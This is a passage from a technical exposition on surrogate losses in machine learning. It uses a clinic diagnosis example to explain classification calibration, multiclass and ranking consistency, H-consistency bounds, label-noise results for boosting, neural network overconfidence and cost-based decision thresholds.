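2. Apply ψ. For a convex function, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values (Jensen's inequality). Since ψ(0) = 0, correctly labelled patients still contribute nothing. In the example, ψ(0.12) = 0.0072, while the average of the ψ values is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
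3. For each mislabelled patient, replace ψ(θ) with H⁻ − H, which is at least as large. For exponential loss the two are equal, so the average stays at 0.04.
4. Compare this with the model's surrogate risk. A mislabelled patient's score is one of those over which H⁻ is the minimum, so it exceeds H by at least H⁻ − H. A correctly labelled patient's risk is never below H. The average excess is therefore at least the average from step 3. In the example it is just above 0.04.

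Most of the slack in the example comes from Jensen's inequality. Bartlett and colleagues prove that no better bound holds for every distribution. If every patient had a 56% chance of illness and a score just below zero, the excess error would again be 0.12, but the excess exponential risk would be barely above 0.0072.

Classification calibration is both necessary and sufficient for consistency. It is sufficient because ψ(θ) is positive for every positive θ exactly when the loss is classification-calibrated, so the excess error must shrink to zero if the excess surrogate risk does. It is necessary because, without it, there is some p at which scores with the wrong label come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk. In a population made up only of patients with this p, the surrogate risk can approach its minimum while every patient gets the wrong label.

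### A test at a margin of zero

A convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at m = 0 and its derivative there is negative.

The derivative of C(f) at a score of zero is (2p − 1) × φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and illness is the more probable label, this derivative is negative, so a slightly positive score has a lower risk than a score of zero. Because C is convex, every negative score has a higher risk than a score of zero. For patients with a 20% probability of illness, the derivative under hinge loss is −0.6 × −1 = 0.6, so the risk falls as the score moves below zero.

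The hinge, squared, truncated squared, exponential and logistic losses all meet the condition. Hinge loss has a corner, but it is at m = 1, where it does no harm. The perceptron criterion fails the condition because its corner is at zero.

Bartlett and colleagues give a less obvious example of failure. Their loss is e^(−2m) for margins of zero or below and e^(−m) for positive margins. It is strictly convex, always falls as the margin grows, and is never below the zero-one loss. But its slope changes abruptly from −2 to −1 at zero. For a patient with a 40% chance of illness, the expected loss is lowest at a score of zero, where it is 1.00, compared with 1.03 at −0.1 and 1.09 at 0.1.

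The best score is exactly zero for every probability of illness from 1/3 to 2/3. A clinic that treats zero as "ill" mislabels patients between 1/3 and 1/2, and one that treats it as "healthy" mislabels those between 1/2 and 2/3. More data would not help, since patients with 40% and 60% chances of illness get the same score. The example also shows that a loss can be an upper bound on the zero-one loss without being classification-calibrated, although Bartlett and colleagues prove that every classification-calibrated loss becomes an upper bound when multiplied by some positive number.

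A surrogate does not have to be convex to be consistent, either. The S-shaped loss 1 − tanh(km), with k positive, has the same ψ as hinge loss, although it has no lowest point and is harder to minimise.

### What a small surrogate risk guarantees

Suppose training brings the excess surrogate risk down to 0.01. Solving ψ(θ) = 0.01 gives the largest possible excess error:

| Loss | Excess surrogate risk 0.01 | Excess surrogate risk 0.0001 |
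|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Truncated squared | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Exponential | 0.141 | 0.0141 |

For exponential loss, 1 − √(1 − θ²) = 0.01 gives θ² = 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so θ is about 0.141. With an excess of 0.01, the clinic's error rate would therefore be at most 7.4% for hinge loss and 20.5% for exponential loss. Zhang's earlier inequality gives the same figures for hinge and truncated squared loss, and 0.1414 for exponential loss.

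*On the Rates of Convergence from Surrogate Risk Minimizers to the Bayes* (Zhang, Liu and Tao, 2018) argues that hinge loss is superior. It assumes that the excess surrogate risk falls in proportion to 1/√n for every loss, where n is the number of training examples. The bound on the excess error then also falls as 1/√n for hinge loss, but only as the fourth root of 1/n for the exponential and logistic losses. Leaving constants aside, the bound with 10,000 patients would be 0.01 for hinge loss and 0.1 for the other two.

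This compares guarantees, not actual error rates, and it depends on excess surrogate risk being equally easy to reduce under each loss. Excess risks under different losses are also not in common units, so an excess of 0.01 does not mean the same model quality under each one. For example, the model that wrongly labels the 20% group ill, with scores just above zero, makes the same mistakes under every loss, but its excess risk is 0.12 under hinge loss, 0.072 under truncated squared loss and 0.04 under exponential loss.

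The bounds also assume the worst distribution, in which every patient's chance of illness is close to 50%. In the clinic's three groups, the two labels' probabilities differ by at least 0.6, so each unit of excess error adds at least ψ(0.6)/0.6 to the surrogate risk. For exponential loss this ratio is one third, so an excess exponential risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.03 instead of 0.141. The bound for truncated squared loss falls from 0.10 to about 0.017, while the bound for hinge loss stays at 0.01. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this improvement for populations in which few patients have a chance of illness close to 50%.

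In the same setting, strictly convex losses also make random variation in the training data matter less as a model approaches the best one in its class, because the two models' losses on individual patients become more similar. *Large margin classifiers*, a shorter version of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's paper, uses this to obtain rates faster than 1/√n. For combinations of simple classifiers like those in AdaBoost, the part of the bound due to limited data can shrink as n^(−3/4) if the simple classifiers have a VC dimension of 1 and no patient's probability is too close to 50%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these faster rates but mainly consider the ordinary case.

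Hinge loss does have a clear advantage when the clinic must also learn which information to keep. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009), in *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences*, study systems that compress the measurements before classifying them, for instance because remote sensors can send only a few bits. Suppose half of the patients are ill, and there are two ways to compress their records:

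- Code A sorts patients into two equal groups, with a 20% and an 80% chance of illness.
- Code B identifies a quarter of the patients as certainly ill and a quarter as certainly healthy, and gives no information about the rest.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error rate | 20% | 25% |
| Lowest hinge risk | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Lowest exponential risk | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Lowest logistic risk (base 2) | 0.72 | 0.50 |

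Code A allows fewer mistakes, but training the code and the classifier together on exponential or logistic loss would select code B. The lowest hinge risk is always twice the lowest error rate, so hinge loss ranks the codes correctly. Nguyen and colleagues prove that hinge loss remains consistent in this setting and that exponential and logistic loss do not. Their result is compatible with the theorem for ordinary classification, which treats the inputs as fixed.

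### What the theorem assumes

The inequality holds for any model, but it guarantees the lowest error rate only if the excess surrogate risk reaches zero. That requires unlimited data and a model class that contains every function, or at least comes arbitrarily close to the best one. Zhang shows how some kernel methods can meet this requirement in the limit by using larger classes of functions as the data grow. With a fixed class, such as the linear functions, the surrogate risk may never get near its overall minimum. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (Zhang and Agarwal, 2020) reports later work suggesting that classification calibration can be of limited value in that case.

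### More than two diagnoses

When there are several possible diagnoses, the model outputs a score for each and the clinic chooses the one with the highest score. Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, found that several natural ways to extend a two-class loss to this setting lose consistency.

Consider a patient with a 45% chance of flu, 35% of pneumonia and 20% of a cold. Crammer and Singer's method applies hinge loss to the gap between the right diagnosis's score and the highest of the other scores. If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1 whatever the patient has. Raising the flu score by g, for g between 0 and 1, lowers the loss to 1 − g if the patient has flu and raises it to 1 + g otherwise. The expected loss becomes

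0.45(1 − g) + 0.55(1 + g) = 1 + 0.1g,

so it is better not to raise the score at all. The lowest expected loss occurs only when all three scores are equal, and the clinic can't tell which diagnosis is most probable. The method compares flu with everything else combined, so it works when one diagnosis has a probability above 50% but can fail when none does. Zhang points out the same weakness in training a separate support vector machine for each diagnosis and choosing the most confident one. Replacing hinge loss with a smooth convex loss does not rescue Crammer and Singer's method.

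Weston and Watkins's method applies a loss to the gap between the right diagnosis's score and each other diagnosis's score, then adds up these losses. With hinge loss, the scores that minimise the expected loss for the same patient are 1 for flu, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for a cold, up to a constant added to all three. These scores give an expected loss of 1.6, but they leave flu and pneumonia tied. The method is consistent if it uses the squared hinge loss instead.

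Lee, Lin and Wahba's method, published in 2004, requires the scores to add up to zero and penalises high scores for the wrong diagnoses. With hinge loss, each wrong diagnosis with score s adds max(0, 1 + s) to the loss. Scores of 2 for flu and −1 for each of the others give a loss of 0 if the patient has flu and 3 otherwise, so the expected loss is 3 × 0.55 = 1.65. Favouring pneumonia in the same way would give 1.95, and favouring a cold 2.40. Favouring the most probable diagnosis always gives the lowest expected loss, so the method is consistent.

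Tewari and Bartlett also examined a method that penalises only a low score for the right diagnosis and again requires the scores to add up to zero. In the table, f_y is the score of the right diagnosis, f_k is the score of any other diagnosis, and φ is the two-class loss.

| Method | Loss for one patient | Hinge | Squared hinge | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crammer and Singer | largest φ(f_y − f_k) | fails | fails | fails |
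| Weston and Watkins | sum of φ(f_y − f_k) | fails | consistent | consistent |
| Lee, Lin and Wahba | sum of φ(−f_k) | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Right diagnosis only | φ(f_y) | fails | fails | fails |

The last method fails even with a smooth loss. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of flu, a 30% chance of pneumonia and no chance of a cold. Scores of 10, 10 and −20 add up to zero and give an expected exponential loss close to zero, because the loss from the cold's score is weighted by a probability of zero. The model can therefore drive the expected loss towards zero without distinguishing flu from pneumonia.

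The derivative test is therefore not enough with more than two classes. Tewari and Bartlett describe a convex two-class loss, max(1 − 2m, 2 − m, 0), that passes the test but makes Lee, Lin and Wahba's method inconsistent. In their geometric analysis, a loss can fail when corners allow the same scores to be best for patients with different leading diagnoses, as also happened with the kinked loss for two classes.

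Cross-entropy with softmax avoids the problem because it is strictly proper, so the most probable diagnosis gets the highest score. Summing one two-class logistic loss per diagnosis is also consistent (*Consistency vs. Realizable H-Consistency*, 2013). Zhang's *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods* (2004) gives general conditions for consistency and shows that some of these methods also estimate probabilities. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári give an equivalent of the ψ bound for several multiclass losses, including logistic regression.

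### Ranking patients

Suppose the clinic wants to rank patients by urgency and asks 20 doctors to compare three patients in pairs. Eleven doctors put Ann before Ben, eleven put Ann before Cara, and nineteen put Ben before Cara. The order Ann, Ben, Cara contradicts 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 of the 60 judgements, fewer than any other order.

A common approach gives each patient a score and applies a margin loss to the difference in scores for every judgement. With exponential loss, the total loss is lowest when Ann's score is 0.46, Ben's is 0.71 and Cara's is 0. This order ranks Ben first and contradicts 21 judgements. Logistic loss gives the same order.

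With only two patients, there would be only one difference to choose, and its sign would match the majority vote. With three, the difference between Ann and Cara must equal the difference between Ann and Ben plus the difference between Ben and Cara. The near-unanimous vote on Ben and Cara favours a large difference, while the close votes favour small ones. The best compromise places Ben above Ann, and having more doctors vote in the same proportions would not change it.

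*The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) gives a general reason to expect convex surrogates for ranking to be inconsistent. Finding the order that contradicts the fewest judgements is NP-hard when there are many items, even if all the proportions are known. A consistent convex surrogate would find it efficiently, so none can exist unless P = NP. In two-class classification, by contrast, choosing the best label is trivial once the probabilities are known. The paper also proves that typical pairwise losses are inconsistent even in low-noise settings where the best order is easy to find, so computational difficulty is not the whole explanation. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan had published a weaker version of this inconsistency result in 2010. In 2012, Calauzènes and colleagues proved that for some widely used ranking measures, no convex loss on the scores is consistent.

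Other ranking problems have consistent solutions. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* shows that a tractable, consistent method is possible when each person supplies complete preferences instead of isolated comparisons. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) considers the task of listing a patient's possible conditions so that those present come before those absent. The usual convex, non-linear pairwise losses are inconsistent there too, but fitting a separate two-class model to each condition and sorting by the results is consistent. Each score then reflects the probability of one condition rather than a compromise between several comparisons. *Top-K Pairwise Ranking* (2024) instead changes the target, and looks for a ranking measure with which convex surrogates can be consistent.

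An inconsistent surrogate may still be useful. *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* (2018) derives bounds on how much a model can learn from one. It also cites work showing that, in some problems, even a consistent convex surrogate may not make learning efficient.

### Building a surrogate from its target

The results so far concern whether a given surrogate suits a target. In *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2019) instead start with the target, which can be any loss on a finite set of predictions, and construct a surrogate from it. They place each prediction at a point in a space of scores, set the surrogate at that point equal to the target loss for that prediction, and fill in the values between the points with a convex function. A link function then converts every score back into a prediction.

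The clinic's two labels can be coded as −1 for "healthy" and 1 for "ill", with a loss of 0 for a right label and 2 for a wrong one. A straight line between these two losses gives 1 − m, where m is the margin, and this equals the hinge loss from m = −1 to m = 1. The loss of 0 or 2 is twice the zero-one loss, so minimising it also minimises the zero-one loss.

Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that this method is equivalent to using convex losses made of flat pieces, such as hinge loss. They also show that, with a suitable link function, every such loss is consistent for the target it embeds. A later paper, *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022), applies this result to surrogates that are inconsistent for their intended target and works out which targets they are consistent for.

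Crammer and Singer's hinge loss is 0 when the right diagnosis leads by 1, 2 when a wrong one leads by 1, and 1 when all the scores are tied. Halved, these are the losses for a clinic that may also answer "don't know", represented by a tie, and counts that answer as half a mistake. For the patient with a 45% chance of flu, "don't know" has an expected loss of 0.50 and "flu" has 0.55, so the tie is the right answer for that clinic. It could use the hinge loss and refer its unclear cases to a specialist, but a clinic that must name a diagnosis for everyone would need a different loss.

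## Where the guarantee fails

Suppose the clinic's model uses one blood value x, recorded as units above or below a reference level, and has one weight w, so that f(x) = wx. The training data contain five ill patients with x = 1, four healthy patients with x = −1 and one healthy patient with x = 20. The margin yf(x) is w for the first nine patients and −20w for the tenth.

| Weight w | Total hinge loss | Mistakes |
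|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 10.55 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | no labels given |
| −0.05 | 9.45 | 9 |
| −1 | 18 | 9 |

Any positive w misclassifies one of the ten patients, but the hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05, which misclassifies nine. Raising w from 0 to 1 lowers the loss on nine patients by 1 each but raises the loss on the tenth by 20.

This example doesn't contradict the consistency of hinge loss. If the model class contained every function, training could choose a score of 1 for x = 1 and −1 for the other two values, with no loss and no mistakes, but the class here contains only straight lines through the origin. Collecting more patients in the same proportions would change nothing. Adding a constant term would help only a little, because the rule with the lowest hinge loss would still make four mistakes. Adding a second measurement that records whether x is above 10 would solve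 the problem.

Switching to another convex loss doesn't help. The slope of the total loss at w = 0 is (9 − 20) × φ′(0), where φ′(0) is the loss's slope at a margin of zero. A convex loss is classification-calibrated only if φ′(0) is negative. The total loss then increases with w at zero, so its lowest values lie at negative weights. Calibration therefore guarantees failure with this class, even though it guarantees success when every function is available. The tenth patient doesn't have to be as extreme as 20, since anything beyond 9 has the same effect.

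### How far the error rate can rise

In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) proved that no convex loss limits how bad this kind of failure can be. However small the best linear rule's error rate is, as long as it is above zero, there are data on which the rule with the lowest surrogate risk has an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%. Their data resemble the example above but have outliers on both sides, so a constant term doesn't help.

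They then considered the case where most patients lie well away from the boundary of some linear rule. If the records are scaled so that none is longer than 1, and a rule whose weight vector has length B gives all but a fraction ν of patients a margin of at least 1, then the patients who meet that margin are at least 1/B from the boundary. In this case, the rule with the lowest hinge loss has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. This is because, under the first rule, patients who meet the margin have zero hinge loss, and the rest have a score no worse than −B and therefore a hinge loss of at most B + 1. The first rule's hinge risk is therefore at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's hinge risk can't be higher, and its error rate is never above its hinge risk.

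With B = 5 and ν = 2%, the bound is 12%. In the ten-patient example, B is 20 after scaling and ν is 10%, so the bound is 210% and guarantees nothing.

Ben-David and colleagues also proved that no convex loss can improve on hinge loss's bound by more than a factor of two, as long as the bound is below 100%. Some losses can do much worse, with worst-case error that grows with the square of B for squared hinge loss and exponentially in B for exponential loss. Logistic loss behaves much like hinge loss when B is large. With B = 50 and ν = 0.02%, hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most about 1%, but on some data exponential loss gives at least 12.5%. These are worst cases, and the error on a clinic's own data may be much lower.

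Ben-David and colleagues note that classification calibration is enough to ensure that minimizing the surrogate also minimizes classification error in two extreme cases, when some linear rule makes no mistakes and when the model class contains every function. A clinic that fits a linear rule to ordinary records usually has a problem that falls between these extremes.

### Wrong labels

This conflict can arise without outliers. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that AdaBoost often did badly when some training labels were wrong, and they usually blamed the exponential loss for putting too much weight on the mislabeled examples. Several later boosting algorithms replaced it with gentler losses. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed that no loss in a broad class solves the problem. The class contains every differentiable convex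 loss that never rises with the margin, is decreasing at a margin of zero and approaches zero for large margins. It includes exponential and logistic loss but not hinge loss, which isn't differentiable at its corner.

Their construction needs only three kinds of record. Here is a version with 40 patients and two measurements, in which all 40 patients are really ill but one in ten of each kind has the label "healthy" by mistake:

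| Record | Patients | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with the lowest exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 1 | 1.27 |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 20 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 10 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The weights (1, 0) label everyone correctly. The weights with the lowest exponential loss are about (1.27, 2.01), and a classifier using them sends the 20 patients in the middle row home.

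If all the labels were right, a large first weight would give every patient a comfortable margin. But one patient with the record (1, 0) has the wrong label, and that patient's loss grows exponentially with the first weight. Each group's loss, taken alone, would be lowest at a score of 1.10, half the logarithm of 9 to 1 odds. Giving the middle group that score through the first measurement alone would require a first weight of about 22, which would raise the wrongly labelled patient's loss to about 3.5 billion. Training therefore keeps the first weight small and raises the second. This helps the last group a great deal and hurts the middle group slightly, but enough to change the sign of the middle group's scores.

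Long and Servedio proved that data like these exist for every loss in their class and every rate of random mislabelling between 0 and 50%, though the value 0.05 has to change with the loss and the rate. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the sum of the absolute weights prevents the failure. Efficient algorithms exist for labels that flip at random, so the cause isn't computational hardness. Some of these algorithms use boosting, but combine their simple classifiers into a branching program, a kind of flow chart, instead of a weighted sum.

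They also explained why their result is compatible with the consistency theorems for boosting, which assume that weighted sums of the simple classifiers can achieve as low a surrogate risk as any function can. A flexible enough model would give all three groups a score of 1.10, and every wrong label would then add the same amount to the loss.

One reply was to change the loss. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proposed the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, which is hinge loss without the floor at zero. It is convex and classification-calibrated, but it escapes Long and Servedio's theorem because it can be negative. If a fraction η of labels flip at random, a patient's expected loss becomes

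(1 − η)(1 − m) + η(1 + m) = 1 − (1 − 2η)m.

The noise makes the line less steep but doesn't change the best weights. The length of the weight vector needs a limit, since the loss could otherwise decrease without limit. The rule learned with the unhinged loss labels all 40 patients above correctly. Van Rooyen and colleagues also showed that any loss in Long and Servedio's class leads to nearly the same rule if training penalises large weights strongly enough, because the penalty keeps all the scores near zero, where every smooth loss is close to a straight line.

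Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, answered that robustness to noise is not the same as accuracy. The unhinged loss adds up the margins, so raising the margin of a correctly classified patient improves it as much as an equal rise for a misclassified one. They constructed data with no wrong labels that a linear rule could classify perfectly, but on which minimizing the unhinged loss gives a rule that gets half the cases wrong. Noise doesn't increase the error rate, because it is already 50%. The ten patients from the start of this section show the same weakness. Their margins add up to −11w, so minimizing the unhinged loss gives a negative weight and nine mistakes. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

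Another response was to give up convexity. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support Freund's BrownBoost, a boosting algorithm with a non-convex loss. Suppose the clinic caps hinge loss at 1 for each of its ten patients, so that no patient can count for more than one mistake. The total is then 1 at w = 1 and 9 at w = −0.05, so a good rule has the lowest loss. But the total peaks at w = 0, and gradient descent from a negative weight never crosses that peak.

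In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) defended convex losses. They observed that later papers had turned the 2009 result into the slogan that noise defeats convex boosting, usually without mentioning that the theorem concerns linear combinations. They strengthened the negative result by extending it to proper losses that treat the two classes differently, then presented a boosting algorithm that minimises the same convex losses over other kinds of model, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules. On Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm learns the best possible classifier with these models at any noise level below 50%, and fails only with linear rules. A decision tree, for instance, can put each of the three kinds of record in its own branch, where nine in ten labels are "ill".

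This reply is convincing about what causes the failure in the construction, but it covers training on the complete population, so it does not show how well the richer models would do on new patients. The two versions of the work also differ on the cause. The first includes a warning that blaming the model class alone would be just as excessive. In the later version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) attribute the failure to linear separators, and not to the losses or the algorithms. The distinction makes no practical difference to a clinic that has to use a linear rule, perhaps because doctors want to check the weights by hand.

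### Bounds that include the model class

The classical theorem compares a model with the best of all functions. A clinic that uses only linear rules would rather know how its model compares with the best linear rule, and consistency can be misleading for that comparison. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) cites Long and Servedio's 2013 finding that, with a restricted class of functions, minimising a consistent loss can leave the error rate at a nonzero constant in cases where minimising an inconsistent loss drives it to zero.

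Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong began publishing a different kind of guarantee in 2022, which they call an H-consistency bound, where H stands for the model class. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, gives the most complete account. For every model in H, the bound has the form

(error rate − lowest error rate in H) + M₀₁ ≤ Γ((surrogate risk − lowest surrogate risk in H) + M_s).

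Γ is an increasing function that depends on the loss and the class. It corresponds to ψ in the classical theorem but works in the opposite direction, converting excess surrogate risk into excess error. For hinge loss, Γ(t) = t if the class can give any single record any score.

M₀₁ and M_s are the minimisability gaps of the zero-one loss and the surrogate. Each gap is the lowest risk that any single function in H achieves over all patients, minus the average loss when each kind of record is given the function in H that does best on it alone. The gap measures how much the risk rises because all records must share the same weights. When H contains every function, a single function can do best on every kind of record, so both gaps are zero and the bound becomes the classical one.

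In the ten-patient example, some weight gives each record a loss of zero when considered alone, so the average is zero under both losses. The lowest hinge risk for a single weight is 0.945 and the lowest error rate is 0.1, and these are the two gaps. The bound then reads

(error rate − 0.1) + 0.1 ≤ (hinge risk − 0.945) + 0.945,

or simply that the error rate is at most the hinge risk. For the trained model, this means that 0.9 is at most 0.945. The bound is correct, but it allows the trained model's error rate to exceed the best linear rule's by up to 84.5 percentage points, and the actual difference is 80.

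The classical theorem leaves out the quantity responsible for the failure. The new bounds identify that quantity, but they don't repair the failure. Zhong describes the gap as a property of the class and the population that nobody can hope to estimate or minimise, so a clinic can't easily check whether its own gap is small.

The bounds show how limits on a model weaken the guarantee. Suppose the constant term in a linear rule must lie between −B and B. Then a patient whose measurements are all zero gets a score in that range, whatever the weights are. For hinge loss with B below 1, Γ(t) becomes t/B, so setting B to 0.5 doubles the bound on the excess error. Zhong proves that these Γ functions are the best possible for their classes, and derives similar ones for neural networks with one hidden layer.

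Some targets have no useful bound of this kind. One example is adversarial robustness, where a prediction counts as wrong if a small change to the input could make it wrong. Zhong shows that, for most model classes in use, the natural convex surrogates for this target have no meaningful H-consistency bound. A version of hinge loss with a cap, like the one in the BrownBoost discussion, has such a bound but isn't convex.

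### Smoothness and the rate of the bound

When a model's surrogate risk is close to the minimum, the shape of Γ near zero determines how much error can remain. Mao and colleagues proved that Γ grows like a square root near zero for convex losses with a continuous second derivative that is positive at a margin of zero. These include exponential and logistic loss, and a similar result holds for cross-entropy with several classes. Frongillo and Waggoner had shown in 2021, under stronger conditions, that Γ grows at least this fast, and that piecewise linear losses, such as hinge loss, have a linear bound.

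The reason is the loss's curvature at zero. If the probabilities of the two labels differ by θ, moving the score a small distance s from zero towards the right label changes the expected loss by about

−θ|φ′(0)|s + ½φ″(0)s².

When the two class probabilities differ by a small amount θ, the quadratic approximation to the expected loss is lowest at s = θ|φ′(0)|/φ″(0), where it is θ²φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)) below its value at s = 0. For exponential loss this drop is θ²/2, so the excess error, θ, can be about the square root of twice the excess surrogate risk. Hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so its expected loss falls in a straight line until the score reaches 1, for a total drop of θ.

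Smooth losses compensate by being easier to minimise. After T steps, standard methods guarantee an excess surrogate risk that shrinks like 1/T for smooth convex losses but only like 1/√T for hinge loss. Substituting these rates into the two kinds of bound gives a rate of 1/√T for the excess error in both cases.

*Linear-Core Surrogates* claims to remove this trade-off with a loss that is straight in the middle and curved outside. The version built from exponential loss is

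- 2 − m for margins between −1 and 1
- e^(1−m) for margins above 1
- e^(−1−m) + 2 for margins below −1

The pieces meet with the same slope, so the loss has no corners. A calculation with the formulas from the classical theorem gives ψ(θ) = θ + 1 − √(1 − θ²), which is the sum of the ψ-functions of hinge loss and exponential loss. It is never below θ, so the bound is linear. There is no contradiction with the square-root theorem, because the new loss has no curvature at zero. (The paper's introduction attributes the slow rate of the older losses to vanishing curvature, but its later discussion correctly attributes it to curvature that doesn't vanish.)

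Another advantage of this loss is that, with unlimited data and every function available, the clinic can recover a patient's probability of illness from the score, which hinge loss does not allow. The best score is then −1.69 for a patient with a 20% chance of illness and −2.95 for one with a 2% chance.

The paper checks the rates by calculating both excess risks exactly for coins that come up heads slightly more than half the time. The excess error is proportional to the excess surrogate risk for the new loss and to its square root for logistic loss. The advantage disappears as the straight part shrinks towards nothing. This confirms the algebra but involves no training. In a training experiment, a version for several classes beat cross-entropy by 2.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after the experimenters corrupted some labels in a way that depended on the image.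 The paper acknowledges that Cao and colleagues published an explicit two-class loss of this kind in 2025, which it treats as a special case of its own family. It still claims the first explicit smooth loss with a linear H-consistency bound, for two classes as well as for more, and notes that their bound applies only when the function class contains every function.

A clinic may not gain much from the faster rate, which concerns how precisely a program minimises the loss. With 1,000 training patients, random variation in the sample can easily shift the error rate by a percentage point or more, and minimising the loss more precisely doesn't reduce that effect.

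The new loss doesn't help when the class is too small, either. According to the paper, its bound ensures that the trained model does nearly as well as the best one in the class, even if the class doesn't contain the best possible classifier. The ten patients are a counterexample. The loss is convex and has a slope of −1 at zero, so it is also minimized at a negative weight, which results in nine mistakes. The inequality still holds, but only because of the gap.

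### Networks that fit every training label

Large neural networks can usually fit their training data completely, so they can score all three kinds of record correctly, and a conflict like the one among the ten patients need not arise. But cross-entropy then has no minimum. Long and Servedio explain why for linear rules on separable data, where scaling up the weights of a rule that makes no mistakes increases every margin and so lowers every loss.

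Without the outlier, nine of the ten patients remain, each with a margin of w. Their average cross-entropy is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10, although the predicted labels are the same at all three values. The loss never reaches zero, and the gradient shrinks along with it. Starting from w = 0, gradient descent with a step size of 1 therefore takes about 150 steps to reach w = 5 and about 22,000 to reach w = 10.

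With more than one weight, the direction of the weight vector can change as its length grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear models, the direction drifts towards the rule with the widest gap between the classes, which Cortes and Vapnik's original method is designed to find. Once the weights are large, a patient's loss is close to e^(−m), so a patient with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as one with a margin of 20. The patients nearest the boundary therefore determine almost the whole gradient, and each step moves the boundary away from them.

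The loss function alone does not determine this rule, because every rule that separates the data can bring the average cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. The training algorithm determines which one results, and Long and Servedio note that different algorithms lead to markedly different classifiers. The clinic can therefore infer little about which classifier it has from a network's near-zero training loss.

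The growing scores also affect the probabilities. Suppose a network at two stages of training diagnoses 1,000 new patients, and for simplicity all its scores have the same size:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Size of every score | 2 | 8 |
| Stated probability of the chosen label | 88% | 99.97% |
| Mistakes | 80 | 70 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The later network makes fewer mistakes, but its cross-entropy on new patients has almost doubled, because each remaining mistake has a loss of 8 instead of about 2. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported this pattern in the image classifiers of the time. As training went on, cross-entropy on test data got worse while the error rate kept improving, and the networks became overconfident.

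One of their remedies was to divide all the scores by a constant chosen on separate data. In the example, dividing by about 3.1 changes the later network's predicted probability to 93%, which matches how often it is right, and lowers its cross-entropy to 0.25. The predicted labels stay the same, and with this rescaling the later network is better than the earlier one by both measures. Squared error needs this correction less because it is lowest at a margin of exactly 1, so minimizing it doesn't keep increasing the scores. This may partly explain why the 2021 study of squared error found probabilities closer to the true ones.

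The later network gives everyone it labels healthy a 0.03% chance of illness. The threshold for treatment is one in eleven, or about 9%, so the clinic would send all of them home, including any whose true chance is 20%.

The classical inequality still holds for these networks, since it covers any model and any distribution of patients. It guarantees a low excess error on new patients if the excess surrogate risk on them is low, but we can't infer anything about the excess error from a high excess surrogate risk. Because cross-entropy in base 2 is never below the zero-one loss, the earlier network's figure of 0.29 guarantees an error rate of at most 41%, and the later network's 0.56 guarantees at most 81%. The true error rates are 8% and 7%, so the later network has the weaker guarantee even though it makes slightly fewer errors.

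A rich model class meets one condition of the consistency theorem, but the theorem also requires the surrogate risk on new patients to approach its minimum. A training loss near zero does not establish that the risk is near its minimum, because a sufficiently large network can reach the same loss on random labels. H-consistency bounds for networks have the same limitation, since they also depend on the surrogate risk on new patients. The clinic can estimate that risk on patients it kept out of training, but it can also use those patients to estimate the error rate directly.

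## The error rate as a stand-in for the user's costs

Even if none of these failures happens and training with the surrogate gives the clinic the Bayes classifier, mistakes still cost 550 per 1,000 patients, compared with 310 under the rule that also treats the 20% group. The Bayes classifier minimizes the expected zero-one loss, which doesn't include the clinic's costs.

### Where to put the threshold

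Let p be a patient's probability of being ill, M the cost of a missed illness and A the cost of a false alarm. Sending the patient home costs pM on average, and treating the patient costs (1 − p)A. Treatment is therefore cheaper when

p > A / (A + M).

For the clinic, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be one half, and the rule would be the Bayes classifier.

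Correct decisions can have costs too. The formula still holds if A is the extra cost of treating a healthy patient instead of sending them home, and M is the extra cost of sending an ill patient home instead of treating them. If treatment also did 1 unit of harm to ill patients, M would be 10 − 1 = 9 and the threshold would rise to 1/10.

Elkan derives the rule in this general form and points out that a two-class decision depends on the costs through a single number, the threshold. The clinic doesn't have to express harm in money, and may not even need an exact ratio. With its three kinds of record, the rule with the least expected harm is the same whenever a missed illness is between 4 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

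### Estimating first and deciding later

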